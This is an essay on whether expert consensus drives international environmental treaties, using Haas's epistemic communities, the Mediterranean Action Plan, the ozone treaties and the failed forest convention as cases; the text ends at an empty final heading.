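# Scientific Consensus, Expert Communities and the Formation of International Regimes

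## Regimes, expert communities and the kinds of agreement

Many hazards cross borders. Sulphur from one country's power stations falls as acid rain on another country's lakes, and no government can protect the ozone layer alone. States that want rules on such a hazard usually have to agree on them by treaty, and they tend to ask experts first how bad the problem is. International relations scholars have therefore long asked whether agreement among experts about a danger leads states to agree on rules.

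Past cases give no simple answer to whether experts must agree before governments adopt rules. Bodansky and Diringer (2010), in *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*, recall that European and North American states adopted their first treaty on acid rain in 1979, when there was little agreement on how severe the problem was. Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues (2007) observe in *International Nonregimes* that governments have negotiated over deforestation since 1990 but have never rallied enough support for a binding global convention. Governments now face the same question over advanced artificial intelligence, where experts disagree about the gravest risks. The terms of the question need to be defined before these cases can help answer it, because "rules", "experts" and above all "agree" each have several meanings.

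### What counts as a regime

Scholars call the body of international rules on one subject a *regime*. Most start from the American political scientist Stephen Krasner's definition, which Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996) describe in *Interests, Power, Knowledge* as the consensus definition of the field. For Krasner, a regime consists of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures, written or unwritten, on which the expectations of states converge in one area of international relations. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct. Norms set out general rights and duties, rules require or forbid particular actions, and procedures are how members make collective choices.

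The ozone treaties illustrate the four parts of a regime. Their principle is that certain industrial chemicals destroy the ozone layer and that states ought to protect it. The norm is a general duty to control those chemicals, and the rules set which ones and by what date. One of the procedures lets the parties tighten the limits as new evidence comes in.

Krasner's definition makes it hard to test whether expert agreement produces regimes. If shared beliefs about causes are already part of what a regime is, then the claim that shared beliefs lead to regimes is partly true by definition. Dimitrov and colleagues avoid this problem with a narrower definition. They count a regime as present where governments have concluded a formal policy agreement, even if the agreement works badly. An area without such an agreement is a *non-regime*.

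The lack of a treaty on many subjects is unsurprising; states do not normally cooperate on street litter, for example. Dimitrov and colleagues therefore add conditions for calling a case a non-regime. At least three countries must already have a domestic policy on the matter, states must stand to gain from cooperating, and at least one other circumstance must favour a treaty, such as pressure from international campaigners or support from the most powerful state. Their examples of non-regimes include small arms, where states tried and failed to agree, and coral reefs, where they never opened formal negotiations.

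Non-regimes matter because they serve as a control group. Networks of experts have been active on both coral reefs and the ozone layer, but no treaty followed on reefs. A researcher who studied only successful treaties could find experts involved in every one and conclude that experts bring treaties about, without noticing that experts were also active on issues where no treaty formed.

*The Study of International Regimes* (Levy, Young and Zürn, 1995) sorts regimes by how formal their rules are and how far expectations converge on them. The ozone treaties score high on both, which makes them what the paper calls classic regimes. The balance of power in nineteenth-century Europe was a tacit regime, with firm expectations but few written rules. The truces of the Bosnian war were "dead letter" regimes, with written rules but little convergence of expectations. Counting treaties therefore misses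 tacit regimes and includes dead letters. It is still the most useful measure for the present question, since anyone can check whether a treaty exists and compare its date with the date on which experts agreed. The count does not measure whether a treaty reduced the harm.

### How a treaty grows

Most regimes form in stages. Ivers's *From issue identification to entry into force* describes the usual sequence for environmental treaties. Somebody puts the problem on the international agenda and defines it. Governments and international organisations then gather facts and try to reach a common view of the problem and of a suitable response. If the political will exists, bargaining follows, normally in a negotiating committee that takes a few years. Signing the treaty signals only an intention to join. A state becomes bound by ratifying it, generally through its parliament, and the treaty enters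 into force after a set number of ratifications. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea took twelve years to reach that number.

Bargaining on environmental problems often first produces a *framework convention*, a treaty that sets aims, creates institutions and provides for joint research but leaves binding limits to later agreements, called protocols. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) took this form, and so did the United Nations climate convention (1992), which gave developed countries only an "aim" of returning their emissions to 1990 levels. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 then added binding targets. After adopting a protocol, the parties tighten its limits. In 1990, for example, after measurements showed a thinner ozone layer than scientists had expected, the parties to the ozone treaties agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons, the main chemicals responsible.

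Bodansky and Diringer give several reasons why states move gradually. States like to test a policy before they commit themselves, and they need time to trust one another and the institutions they have set up. The reason most relevant to experts is that it takes a long time to agree on whether a problem exists and what to do about it. The 1979 acid rain convention provided for monitoring and research rather than binding cuts, and the results helped persuade governments to adopt protocols on particular pollutants. In that case, much of the expert agreement came after the first treaty and partly because of it. Regimes can also stall, and some have gone backwards when governments lost interest.

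### Epistemic communities

The idea that experts can steer states through these stages owes most to the political scientist Peter Haas. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the essay that opened a special journal issue on the subject, defined an *epistemic community* as a network of professionals who have recognised expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. Its members have four things in common:

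- **Values.** They hold the same principled beliefs, which give them a reason to act: for instance, that people ought not to poison a sea on which others depend.
- **Causal beliefs.** They agree on what produces the problem, and so on which policy would have which effect.
- **Tests of validity.** They weigh evidence by the same standards, which they have set among themselves.
- **A policy enterprise.** They direct their professional work at a common set of problems, in the conviction that human welfare will gain by it.

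Haas expects such networks to gain influence mainly when officials are uncertain and turn to them for advice. The members need not be natural scientists. In the case studies in the same journal issue, the group that worked on the ozone layer drew its authority from atmospheric science, while others drew theirs from economics or engineering. Some communities stay within one country, but Haas thinks those that spread across borders through conferences, journals and joint research have a more lasting effect.

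A group that lacks any one of the four features is not an epistemic community. Members of an interest group share a goal, but they may not share causal beliefs, and the knowledge they rely on may be in dispute. Haas adds that if new findings undermined their causal beliefs, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. He cites M. J. Peterson's study of whaling, which distinguishes cetologists (scientists who study whales) from the managers of the whaling industry and from the environmentalists who lobbied against it. Members of a profession share methods and a body of knowledge but have no joint policy aim. Economists as a whole are a profession, while a school within economics, such as the Keynesians, may be an epistemic community.

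The withdrawal test is hard to apply because researchers seldom get to watch a whole network of experts lose confidence in its own account. Under this definition, an epistemic community may also be a small part of its field. Its internal agreement is then much less than a *scientific consensus*, which is broad agreement among the relevant experts on a stated question. In the effort to clean up the Mediterranean, for example, several groups of natural scientists allied themselves with a community of ecologists although, as Haas notes, they did not share all of its beliefs.

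### Four questions on which experts may agree

A claim of consensus is meaningful only if it specifies the question that experts agree on. Suppose that mould appears in a block of flats and the owners call in experts. A surveyor can tell them the *extent* of the problem, meaning how many flats have mould and whether it is spreading. A plumber may find that the *cause* is a leaking roof and not tenants drying their washing indoors. A doctor can explain the *consequences*, including whether the mould is merely ugly or harms children's lungs, and whether spores from one flat reach the others. A builder can advise on the *remedy*, meaning what would get rid of the mould and how much it would cost.

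Agreement on a problem's extent, causes or consequences does not bring agreement on the other two. Everyone may accept that mould has reached twelve flats while the plumber and the surveyor still disagree about the roof. Even if the roof is clearly the cause, the doctor may not know whether anybody will fall ill. The owners also care about some answers more than others. An owner in a dry flat downstairs has little reason to pay for a new roof until she hears about the spores. Governments are in a similar position with hazards that begin in other countries. In other work comparing ozone with forests, Dimitrov puts the greatest weight on agreement about consequences that cross borders.

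A *hazard consensus* is agreement that a problem is real and harmful, and on its extent, causes and consequences. A *remedy consensus* is agreement on which measures would work and what they would cost. Someone who says that experts agree about climate change may mean only the hazard, while a listener may take this to mean that experts know what governments should do.

When experts agreed matters as well as which question they agreed on. According to Ivers, inconclusive science held back the climate negotiations of the early 1990s. Anyone who assumes that scientists were as confident then as they are now will think governments ignored a firmer finding than they had. A fair test of whether consensus leads to rules has to use what experts agreed on at the time of the negotiations.

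### Agreement among scientists and acceptance by governments

Scientists can agree on a finding that governments do not accept, and governments can accept a finding but decline to act on it. Ivers holds that strong scientific agreement is likely to encourage action, but that governments sometimes dismiss science that conflicts with their agendas. The United States kept emission targets out of the climate convention because it judged them too costly while the science and the likely effects remained uncertain. It could take this position without denying that the climate was changing.

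Governments' statements about experts are poor evidence of why they acted. Haas acknowledges that some politicians seek advice to justify a policy they have already chosen, and can blame the advisers if it goes wrong. Others use estimates of probability as grounds to wait, which leaves the decision to their successors. He also maintains that advisers called in for such reasons sometimes end up imposing their own views. To show that experts had an effect, a researcher therefore has to find a government that changed its position after receiving advice, or compare an advised government with one that had no such advisers.

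Governments and international bodies have tried to bring the two kinds of agreement closer together through *assessment panels*, which review existing research for governments. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies set up in 1988. In its first report, in 1990, the panel confirmed the threat of climate change and called for a global treaty. The UN General Assembly launched negotiations that December.

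### Three families of explanation and the cases

Expert agreement is only one candidate for explaining why regimes form. Hasenclever and colleagues sort the theories into three schools:

- **Knowledge.** States often do not know in advance what they want on a complex problem. What they learn about its causes and effects shapes their aims, and so shapes whether they can agree.
- **Interests.** States create regimes when each of them expects to be better off with common rules than without them.
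- **Power.** The distribution of power among states decides which rules come about and whom they favour, and much depends on whether the strongest states want them.

A single treaty may fit more than one of these accounts. Even Haas, the best-known advocate of the first, writes that the international distribution of power strongly affects how far states follow the experts.

The cases below include treaties made before experts agreed, treaties made decades after they agreed, and one subject with no binding treaty. They also include *precautionary rules*, restrictions that governments adopt before science has established the harm.

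| Hazard | What experts agreed at the time | Rules that followed, or did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mediterranean pollution, 1970s | The sea was polluted; joint monitoring later showed how much came from land | Barcelona Convention, 1976; protocol on pollution from land, 1980 |
| Ozone loss, 1980s | More ultraviolet light would cause skin cancer; the size of the loss was in dispute | Vienna Convention, 1985; Montreal Protocol, 1987, and later tightening |
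| Deforestation, from 1990 | Forests were shrinking, and the main causes were known; effects across borders were unclear | No binding global convention |
| Acid rain in Europe, from the 1970s | Little agreement on severity at first, more after joint research | Framework convention, 1979; protocols on emissions from 1985 |
| Nuclear fallout, 1950s and early 1960s | Fallout spread around the world; the harm from low doses was in dispute | Treaty of 1963 against tests in the air, in space and under water |
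| Climate change, from 1990 | Human emissions would warm the planet; remedies and costs were in dispute | Framework convention, 1992; Kyoto Protocol, 1997; non-binding Copenhagen Accord, 2009; Paris Agreement, 2015 |
| Tobacco, lead and asbestos | Each caused serious disease | Tobacco convention only in 2003; mostly national bans on leaded petrol and asbestos |
| Whaling and fisheries | Many catches were larger than the stocks could bear | Catch limits often above the advice; a moratorium on commercial whaling, 1982, that went beyond it |
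| Unproven harms, such as those from genetically modified organisms | No agreement that the harm would occur | Precautionary rules, such as the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, 2000 |
| Catastrophe from advanced AI | No agreement on how likely it is or what would prevent it | No binding treaty on this risk as of October 2026 |

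## How experts gain influence inside governments: the Mediterranean Sea

An epistemic community has no vote in a treaty negotiation, so its members can affect the result only through the governments that negotiate. Haas describes four steps by which this could happen. The case he has studied at greatest length is the effort to clean up the Mediterranean in the 1970s.

### From a request for advice to a common position

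The sequence starts with uncertainty, by which Haas means ignorance of a physical process, such as where a pollutant goes, whom it harms, and what would happen if states restricted it. Officials have rules of thumb for guessing what other governments intend, but without knowledge of the physical process, a government may not know its own interest. Officials do not always notice what they don't know, and often ask for help only after a crisis or a failed policy. If ministers already knew what they wanted and chose advisers who would endorse it, this step did not occur.

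The experts then interpret the problem by explaining its causes and effects, rather than supplying raw measurements. Officials use that explanation to work out what their country stands to lose, though sometimes the experts tell them directly. This works only if the experts agree among themselves. Where they disagree, Haas finds that politics tends to decide the matter. If governments would have written a treaty with the same content without the experts, the interpretation had no effect.

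Next, some of the experts take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and the secretariats of international organisations, where they draft background papers, brief diplomats and apply the rules. Haas calls this institutionalisation. It matters because a minister can shelve a report, but permanent staff remain after the alarm has passed. Often this step is missing, because the experts only advise from outside or senior officials keep them away from decisions. Haas cites earlier research which found that many foreign ministries resisted intrusion by technical ministries, and that scientists had at best a slight and passing influence on American policy.

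In the last step, national positions converge as experts in several capitals give their governments similar advice. One government's change of mind may also influence others. Cooperation may then survive even if the strongest states can no longer compel it. If governments with experts in office moved no further than governments without them, the experts probably did not cause the convergence.

Even a network that completes the first three steps may not produce a treaty, because its members may conclude that cooperation is not worthwhile. Haas gives the example of international commodity arrangements, in which governments tried to manage trade in raw materials jointly. New research led to a consensus that cooperation would bring no mutual gains, and the efforts collapsed.

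### The Mediterranean Action Plan

By the early 1970s, people on Mediterranean beaches could see tar balls on the sand, films of oil on the water, and sewage. Yet scientists had not agreed on where most of the pollution came from or what to do about it, and the region had almost no marine science of its own. Officials knew even less. Haas recalls in *Environment*, a later survey of pollution treaties, that they did not know which pollutants their own countries released, how much had built up in the sea, or how it affected human health.

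Haas argues that this ignorance helped the scientists, because politicians who could not tell which industries would resist controls took a risk they would otherwise have avoided. The tourist trade, for example, vigorously opposed any public admission that the sea was dangerous. The argument is plausible but hard to check, since it depends on what politicians would have done if they had known more.

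The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), created after the 1972 Stockholm conference, brought the coastal states together. In 1975 they adopted the Mediterranean Action Plan, which combined legal work, a research programme called MED POL and, from 1977, studies of economic development along the coast. In 1976 they adopted the Barcelona Convention, a framework convention, along with two protocols. One covered dumping from ships and aircraft, and the other covered cooperation after oil spills and similar emergencies.

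These first rules dealt with visible pollution. People assumed that the oil came from tankers because the Mediterranean was one of the world's busiest oil routes. Researchers had done too little work on pollution from land for governments to address it. The Mediterranean states therefore created their regime when experts agreed that the sea was polluted but had not agreed on the main causes, and they included in it the means of finding those causes.

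Several developing countries distrusted the effort to control pollution in the Mediterranean. At Stockholm their governments had worried that protecting the environment would mean giving up economic growth. Algeria's president, Houari Boumediene, said in the early 1970s that he opposed a better environment if it meant less bread for Algerians. His government stayed out of the Barcelona Convention in 1976. Developing states also had little means of checking claims from the richer northern countries, where most of the region's marine scientists worked. Algeria, for example, had no laboratory that could verify a French estimate of its pollution.

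UN agencies funded MED POL at first. Its opening phase, from 1976 to 1980, was spent mostly on setting up research centres, training scientists and getting laboratories to measure pollution in the same way, because methods differed so widely that nobody could compare the results. The plan's scientific adviser defended routine monitoring as a way to train junior staff to take samples, so that senior scientists could turn to harder questions. More than a hundred institutions took part in the second phase, from 1981 to 1995. Governments on the southern shore thus gained equipment and scientists of their own, whose results they had more reason to believe.

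As evidence grew that much of the pollution came from land, governments negotiated a protocol on land-based pollution, signed in 1980 and in force from 1983. It covers coastal outfalls, rivers, run-off and pollution that falls from the air. Regulating these sources was much more expensive than regulating dumping at sea, because it affected factories, farms and city sewers. The experts seem to have changed what governments were prepared to discuss on this issue.

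The experts had less effect on the protocol's details. The political scientist Gabriela Kütting points out in *Distinguishing Between Institutional and Environmental Effectiveness in International Environmental Agreements* that its lists of substances came from European Community law and from similar rules for the north-east Atlantic. Governments also interfered with the research. Laboratories completed only two of the thirteen projects in MED POL's first phase. Haas, whose book on the plan Kütting quotes, blames France, a major funder, which blocked money for studies whose results could have weakened its position in the talks on which pollutants the protocol should cover and by what routes they reached the sea. Here a government shaped the experts' findings, which is the reverse of what Haas's mechanism predicts.

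### Comparing governments with and without experts in office

The strongest evidence for the mechanism comes from differences between countries. All the Mediterranean governments could draw on the same research programme, so differences in their policies cannot come from the research alone. Haas sets out a procedure for testing whether the experts caused such differences. The researcher first identifies the community's members by looking for names that recur on lists of delegates and among the people who draft background reports or brief diplomats. Their early publications, speeches and testimony to legislatures show what they believed before they had any official role. The researcher then traces what they did and asks which other outcomes they ruled out. Finally, the researcher compares the country's policy with that of countries where the experts were inactive, and with its own policy before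 they arrived and after they left.

In a 1989 study of the Mediterranean, Haas reported that, as his theory predicts, governments supported the plan more strongly and adopted broader pollution controls where ecologists and marine scientists had established themselves in the administration. His most striking case was Algeria, whose government had regarded pollution control as a threat to industrialisation but joined the convention in 1981, after scientists sympathetic to the plan had gained influence over environmental policy there. Because Algeria changed its position, the case is evidence against the idea that only governments already in favour of the plan appointed such scientists.

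The comparison has limits. A government that is becoming more interested in the environment will probably hire more ecologists, so the appointments may be a result of the change rather than its cause. The regime had also strengthened these experts, which makes it difficult to treat them as an independent force. And the plan offered developing states laboratories and training as well as information, while its programme of practical projects gave priority to reducing economic inequality between the Mediterranean states. A government could have joined for those benefits without changing its mind about pollution.

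Algeria's spending on its own pollution controls could help separate these explanations. If its scientists had persuaded the government, it should have paid for controls on its own factories and sewers, whereas if it joined for the benefits, it should have accepted the equipment and done little else. Haas found that governments like Algeria's adopted broader controls at home, which favours persuasion, though the number of countries is small and they differ in many other ways.

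Later research has done little to settle the matter. Two decades after Haas's essay, Cross (2013) found in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most work on the subject had focused narrowly on groups of scientists and examined single cases, which provide no control group.

### Whether the sea became cleaner

Critics of the Mediterranean plan accept that it produced cooperation but doubt that it did much for the sea. Kütting calls an agreement institutionally effective if its members take part, hold reviews and change their behaviour somewhat, and environmentally effective if it contains what is needed to stop the damage. In her view, the plan was effective only institutionally.

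Her evidence comes mostly from the treaty texts. The two 1976 protocols covered dumping and accidents but not the oil that tankers routinely discharged during loading and unloading, although oil was the chief concern at the time. A separate global convention on pollution from ships restricted these discharges, but not every Mediterranean state had joined it. The 1980 protocol set no emission limits and only committed its parties to adopt guidelines on them gradually. In 1985 the parties agreed on ten priority targets for reducing discharges over the following decade but did not write them into the legal part of the plan.

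Kütting also thinks that the MED POL research programme had little influence on policy because governments did not act on its results. If she is right, this weakens Haas's claim that expert advice turned into rules, even if the experts had gained posts. She mentions another scholar, Boxer, who argued that governments did not want to generate data that they would have to act on, at great cost, to keep tourism and fishing in business.

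Haas reaches the opposite verdict on the sea. He writes in his later survey that the plan "has reversed much of the decline" of the Mediterranean, but gives no measurements. Kütting gives no series of measurements either. She describes "dead" areas with too little oxygen for life, and damage to the sea-grass meadows of the eastern basin. This is evidence that the sea was in poor condition, but it might have been worse without the plan. She also contradicts herself about the 1980 protocol, saying in one place that it imposed no time limits and in another that it did. Testing either verdict would require comparable readings of the same pollutants at the same places from the 1970s onwards. The region had few laboratories when the plan began, so the early part of such a record is thin.

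The dispute affects the causal claim less than it may seem to, since a regime can form without repairing the damage. The Mediterranean states adopted a convention and then extended it to pollution from land, and Haas's mechanism may explain both. But this does not answer all of Kütting's evidence, because Haas's theory also predicts that governments will adopt policies that the experts favour, and a protocol without emission limits is weak evidence of that.

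The parties have since tightened some of the rules. They revised the convention in 1995, and the revision took effect in 2004. By 2026, 21 coastal states and the European Union were parties to the convention, which had seven protocols. Regional plans under the amended protocol on land-based pollution now set measures and deadlines, including for marine litter and urban waste water. The parties also jointly asked the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, to limit the sulphur in ships' fuel across the whole sea, and the limit took effect in May 2025. These changes partly address Kütting's complaint about missing deadlines, though they came decades after the experts first took up their posts.

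### When officials listen

Experts had advantages in the Mediterranean that they may not have on other issues. Haas expected an epistemic community to have most influence when officials were regulating something for the first time and had no fixed views on it. In the same journal issue, G. John Ikenberry studied the economists who helped plan the post-war economy and found that experts could agree only on matters at some distance from political conflict. Marine chemistry in 1975 fitted both descriptions, since few politicians had a public position on it and few voters followed it.

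In a 2004 article, Haas used the term *usable knowledge* for advice that officials can act on. It has to be credible, so that they believe it, and legitimate, so that they do not suspect another country of having arranged the result. It also has to be salient, meaning that it arrives in time and bears on a decision they face. He added that scientists should reach agreement at some distance from governments and only then pass it on, through a body that both sides trust.

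MED POL met these conditions unevenly. It made the findings more legitimate by giving developing states their own laboratories, which is probably why it mattered so much for countries such as Algeria. If Kütting is right that the programme had no effective link to the people who wrote the rules, its results were often not salient. Distance from governments was the hardest condition to meet, because monitoring a whole sea requires public money every year, and the network measures the pollution of the governments that fund it.

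## Agreement on consequences: the ozone treaties and the missing forest treaty

The governments that negotiated over the ozone layer in the 1980s had no evidence as plain as the dirty sea that Mediterranean governments could see before they agreed on any rules. In September 1987 they agreed to halve their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Scientists had not shown that the ozone layer was thinning around the world, but they agreed on what would happen to people if it did.

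In the forest talks that began three years later, governments had good figures on how fast forests were disappearing and knew the main reasons. But they had little firm evidence that the loss harmed other countries, and they never concluded a treaty. In *Science and international environmental policy*, Dimitrov (2006) compares successes such as ozone with failures such as forests, and he bases his emphasis on cross-border consequences mainly on this comparison.

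### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used CFCs to cool refrigerators, propel sprays and make foam. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks these gases down, so they drift upwards over the years until strong ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms.

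A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂). The resulting chlorine monoxide then loses its oxygen to a free oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂), which leaves the chlorine free to react with more ozone. Because chlorine acts as a catalyst, one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before some other reaction binds it in a harmless compound.

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed this mechanism for CFCs in 1974. They reasoned from laboratory chemistry and the amount of CFCs that industry was releasing, without any measurements of ozone loss. By the early 1980s, the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway had nevertheless banned CFCs from most spray cans.

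Forecasts of eventual ozone loss rose and fell as chemists remeasured the reaction rates. The US National Academy of Sciences put the loss at about 16 per cent in 1979 but only 2 to 4 per cent in 1984, which gave hesitant governments a reason to wait. Treaty talks had meanwhile split between the Toronto group, which included the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries and wanted other states to restrict CFCs as its members had done, and the European Community, which preferred a cap on CFC production capacity. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 was therefore only a framework convention, but the parties also asked UNEP to reopen talks on a protocol and aim to finish within two years.

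### What experts agreed on in 1987

Until the late 1970s, each country assessed ozone science separately, often through a single institution, and other governments could easily dismiss the results. Robert Watson, a British atmospheric chemist at the US space agency NASA, pushed for a joint assessment. Scientists from many countries wrote the three-volume report, published in 1986, and the bodies that funded it had no say in its findings.

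The assessment found no statistically significant trend in total ozone in records from the world's ground stations. Satellite readings appeared to show a decline, but the instruments had drifted, so nobody could be sure how much of the decline was real.

Most atmospheric chemists accepted that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone in the stratosphere, but they did not agree that it had already done so, or by how much. Stations had measured a large loss over Antarctica. Some scientists blamed chlorine for it, some blamed shifts in air circulation, and others blamed nitrogen compounds linked to the solar cycle. The causes were therefore in dispute only in the sense that experts had no agreed explanation for the losses they had observed.

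Experts disagreed much less about the consequences. Losing 1 per cent of the ozone lets through roughly 2 per cent more harmful ultraviolet light. Doctors knew that fair-skinned people in sunnier places had more skin cancer, and that ultraviolet light caused tumours in laboratory animals. Experts were less sure about the effects on crops, on plankton and on melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer. CFCs mix throughout the atmosphere whichever country releases them, so every country could expect harm from everyone's emissions.

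Scientists agreed that more people would develop cancer if the ozone layer thinned, but a health ministry could not estimate the number of cases without some idea of how much ozone would disappear. The governments acted on a forecast of harm from an accepted mechanism and tolerated a wide range of error in that forecast.

*Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas's study of the ozone case, gives the main role to a network of atmospheric scientists and concerned officials. It first appeared in the same 1992 journal issue as his essay on epistemic communities. The network gathered the evidence, passed it to governments and CFC manufacturers, and helped both to work out policies. Its members included Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian microbiologist who headed UNEP, and officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency. They agreed that governments should sign a treaty at once, which was a much narrower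 agreement than one among all ozone scientists on the state of the ozone layer.

### Findings and steps from 1974 to 1992

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It froze CFC production and use at 1986 levels, then required cuts of 20 per cent and finally 50 per cent. Developing countries had ten more years to comply. The findings that most people now associate with the protocol came after it was signed but before its later amendments.

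| What scientists reported | What governments did next |
|---|---|
| 1974: CFCs could release chlorine that destroys ozone | National bans on most spray cans that used CFCs, from 1978 |
| 1976–1984: forecasts of eventual loss ranged from 2 to more than 16 per cent | Vienna Convention, 1985: research, no limits |
| 1985–1986: a large loss over Antarctica without an agreed cause; no clear worldwide trend | Montreal Protocol, 1987: a 50 per cent cut by 1999 |
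| 1988: losses over the northern mid-latitudes as well, and CFCs as the main cause of the Antarctic loss | London, 1990: a full phase-out of CFCs by 2000 |
| 1991: losses in spring and summer too, when people spend more time outdoors | Copenhagen, 1992: the phase-out brought forward to 1996 |

In March 1988, an international panel organised by NASA reported that ozone over the northern mid-latitudes had fallen by between 1.7 and 3 per cent since 1969, more than natural variation could explain. This was the first firm evidence of how much ozone had been lost outside Antarctica. Scientists therefore reached full consensus on the hazard after the Montreal Protocol of 1987 but before the London amendments of 1990. That consensus may explain why governments went from halving CFCs to abolishing them, but it cannot explain why they created the regime, which already existed.

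Even for the tightening, the order of events is only suggestive. By 1990 manufacturers, including the American company DuPont, were developing substitutes, which also made a phase-out easier to accept regardless of the state of the ozone layer.

### Whether the ozone hole influenced the negotiators

In May 1985, two months after governments signed the Vienna Convention, Joseph Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their station at Halley Bay was falling far below its earlier level every southern spring. No model had predicted this, and the team had at first suspected that its instruments were faulty. NASA's satellite data confirmed the loss and showed that it covered an area about the size of the continental United States.

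Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, maintained that delegates deliberately left the ozone hole out of the talks. No theory could yet explain it, and if later work in Antarctica pointed to a natural cause, opponents could have used that to discredit the whole case for controls. The negotiators relied instead on model forecasts of average ozone loss worldwide. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, found that all the records of the negotiations and of the scientific advice fit this account. American expeditions to Antarctica in 1986 and 1987 collected the evidence that tied the hole to chlorine, but scientists kept the latest results from the delegates and announced them in Washington on 30 September 1987, two weeks after the signing.

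Litfin (1994) gives the ozone hole a larger part, arguing in *Ozone discourses* that it created a sense of crisis that changed what negotiators were willing to accept, although it was not on the agenda. She stresses the "knowledge brokers" who carried findings from scientists to policymakers, a description that fits Watson. In October 1985 he showed NASA's maps to Farman's team at the American embassy in London. The maps coloured the area of low ozone so that it looked like a hole over the whole continent. They went into the 1986 assessment and appeared in US Senate hearings. Watson also showed pictures of the hole to delegates, one of whom later compared keeping it off the agenda to a judge striking a remark from the record after the jury has heard it.

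The two accounts can both be true, since Benedick describes the arguments that delegates used and Litfin describes what moved them. The timing of each side's position gives some evidence of the delegates' motives. The United States and its allies in the Toronto group wanted controls before anybody had reported the hole, so the hole cannot have been their reason. The European Community moved from a cap on factory capacity to a 50 per cent cut between 1985 and 1987, while the maps were spreading, and Watson later recalled that its delegates were among those most struck by them. This is only weak support for Litfin, because Watson had an interest in the effect of his own presentations and the Community was also under pressure from the trade measures that the protocol would contain. Internal European papers recording why officials changed their minds would be much better evidence than interviews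 given years later.

If Litfin is right, Dimitrov's reading of the case needs some correction. Delegates who had seen the maps did have evidence about the extent of ozone loss, which had been measured over one part of the globe and was larger than any forecast. They still had no agreed cause for it. But the maps alarmed people because they already knew what more ultraviolet light would do to them, so agreement on consequences remains part of either explanation.

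### The ozone layer since the treaties

Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol. Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000. They have since fallen by about a third relative to the levels before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's release *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

The WMO and UNEP sponsor a scientific assessment every four years. The latest complete one, from 2022, projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries kept their current policies. It also found unexpectedly large emissions of some CFCs that factories still use as raw material for other chemicals, as the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes. The next assessment's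 executive summary is already out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) page.

The ozone hole varies too much from year to year for a single season to show much about this recovery. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest in more than two decades. WMO (2026) put that season's largest ozone shortfall at 36.7 million tons, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade and the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (The Pulse of NH, 2026) gives its greatest extent as 10.5 million square miles, about 27 million square kilometres.

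NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, attributes the greater loss to weather and considers the long-term recovery still on track. An unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates cold Antarctic air, prolonged the destruction. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine had still been at its 2000 peak. Such large differences between consecutive years help explain why scientists in 1986, with shorter records and poorer instruments, could not find a trend.

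### Forests: known losses and no convention

In July 1990, the leaders of the seven largest industrial democracies called for a global convention on forests. Governments discussed it while preparing for the 1992 UN Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. They already knew a good deal about the problem. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) had surveyed the world's forests for decades, and its assessment for 1990 put the loss of tropical forest in the 1980s at about 15 million hectares a year. Researchers disagreed about how much each cause contributed, but they agreed that people were clearing land for crops and cattle, cutting timber and gathering fuel.

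Scientists knew the consequences of deforestation well only close to the felled trees, where soil washed away, streams flooded or dried up, and people lost wood and income. Most of this harm fell on the country that had cleared the forest. Two effects reached further, and scientists could measure neither with much confidence. Felling destroyed species, but estimates of how many species existed varied severalfold. It also released carbon dioxide, which the IPCC estimated in 1990 at 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon a year, plus or minus 1 billion.

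A government with few forests therefore could not say what it stood to lose if Brazil or Malaysia cleared theirs, while Brazil and Malaysia knew exactly what they would lose by stopping. In the ozone talks, by contrast, every delegation could expect some harm to its own population from ozone depletion. Dimitrov's argument links knowledge to treaties at this step, because only knowledge about shared harm shows states that they have an interest in what other states do.

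Malaysia and India led the opposition to a forest convention, which they saw as a claim by richer countries on their natural resources. The Earth Summit adopted a statement of principles that is not legally binding and affirms each state's right to use its own forests. Two temporary UN bodies continued the discussion until 2000, when governments set up the permanent UN Forum on Forests. In 2007 its members agreed on another voluntary instrument.

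Coral reefs seem to fit the same pattern. A reef usually lies within one country's waters, and when it dies, that country's fishing villages, beaches and tourist trade suffer most. In 1994 eight governments founded the International Coral Reef Initiative, but only as a voluntary partnership. But reefs are a weaker test than forests, because scientists in the 1990s had surveyed few of them and could only guess at the worldwide loss. Experts therefore agreed on neither the extent of the loss nor the harm across borders, and either gap could explain the lack of a treaty.

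Reefs also show that it matters who causes the harm and who suffers it. Warmer seas kill corals, so a country with reefs has a stake in emissions on the other side of the world. The countries that release most of those emissions lose little when the reefs die, so they have less reason to bargain.

### Limits of the comparison

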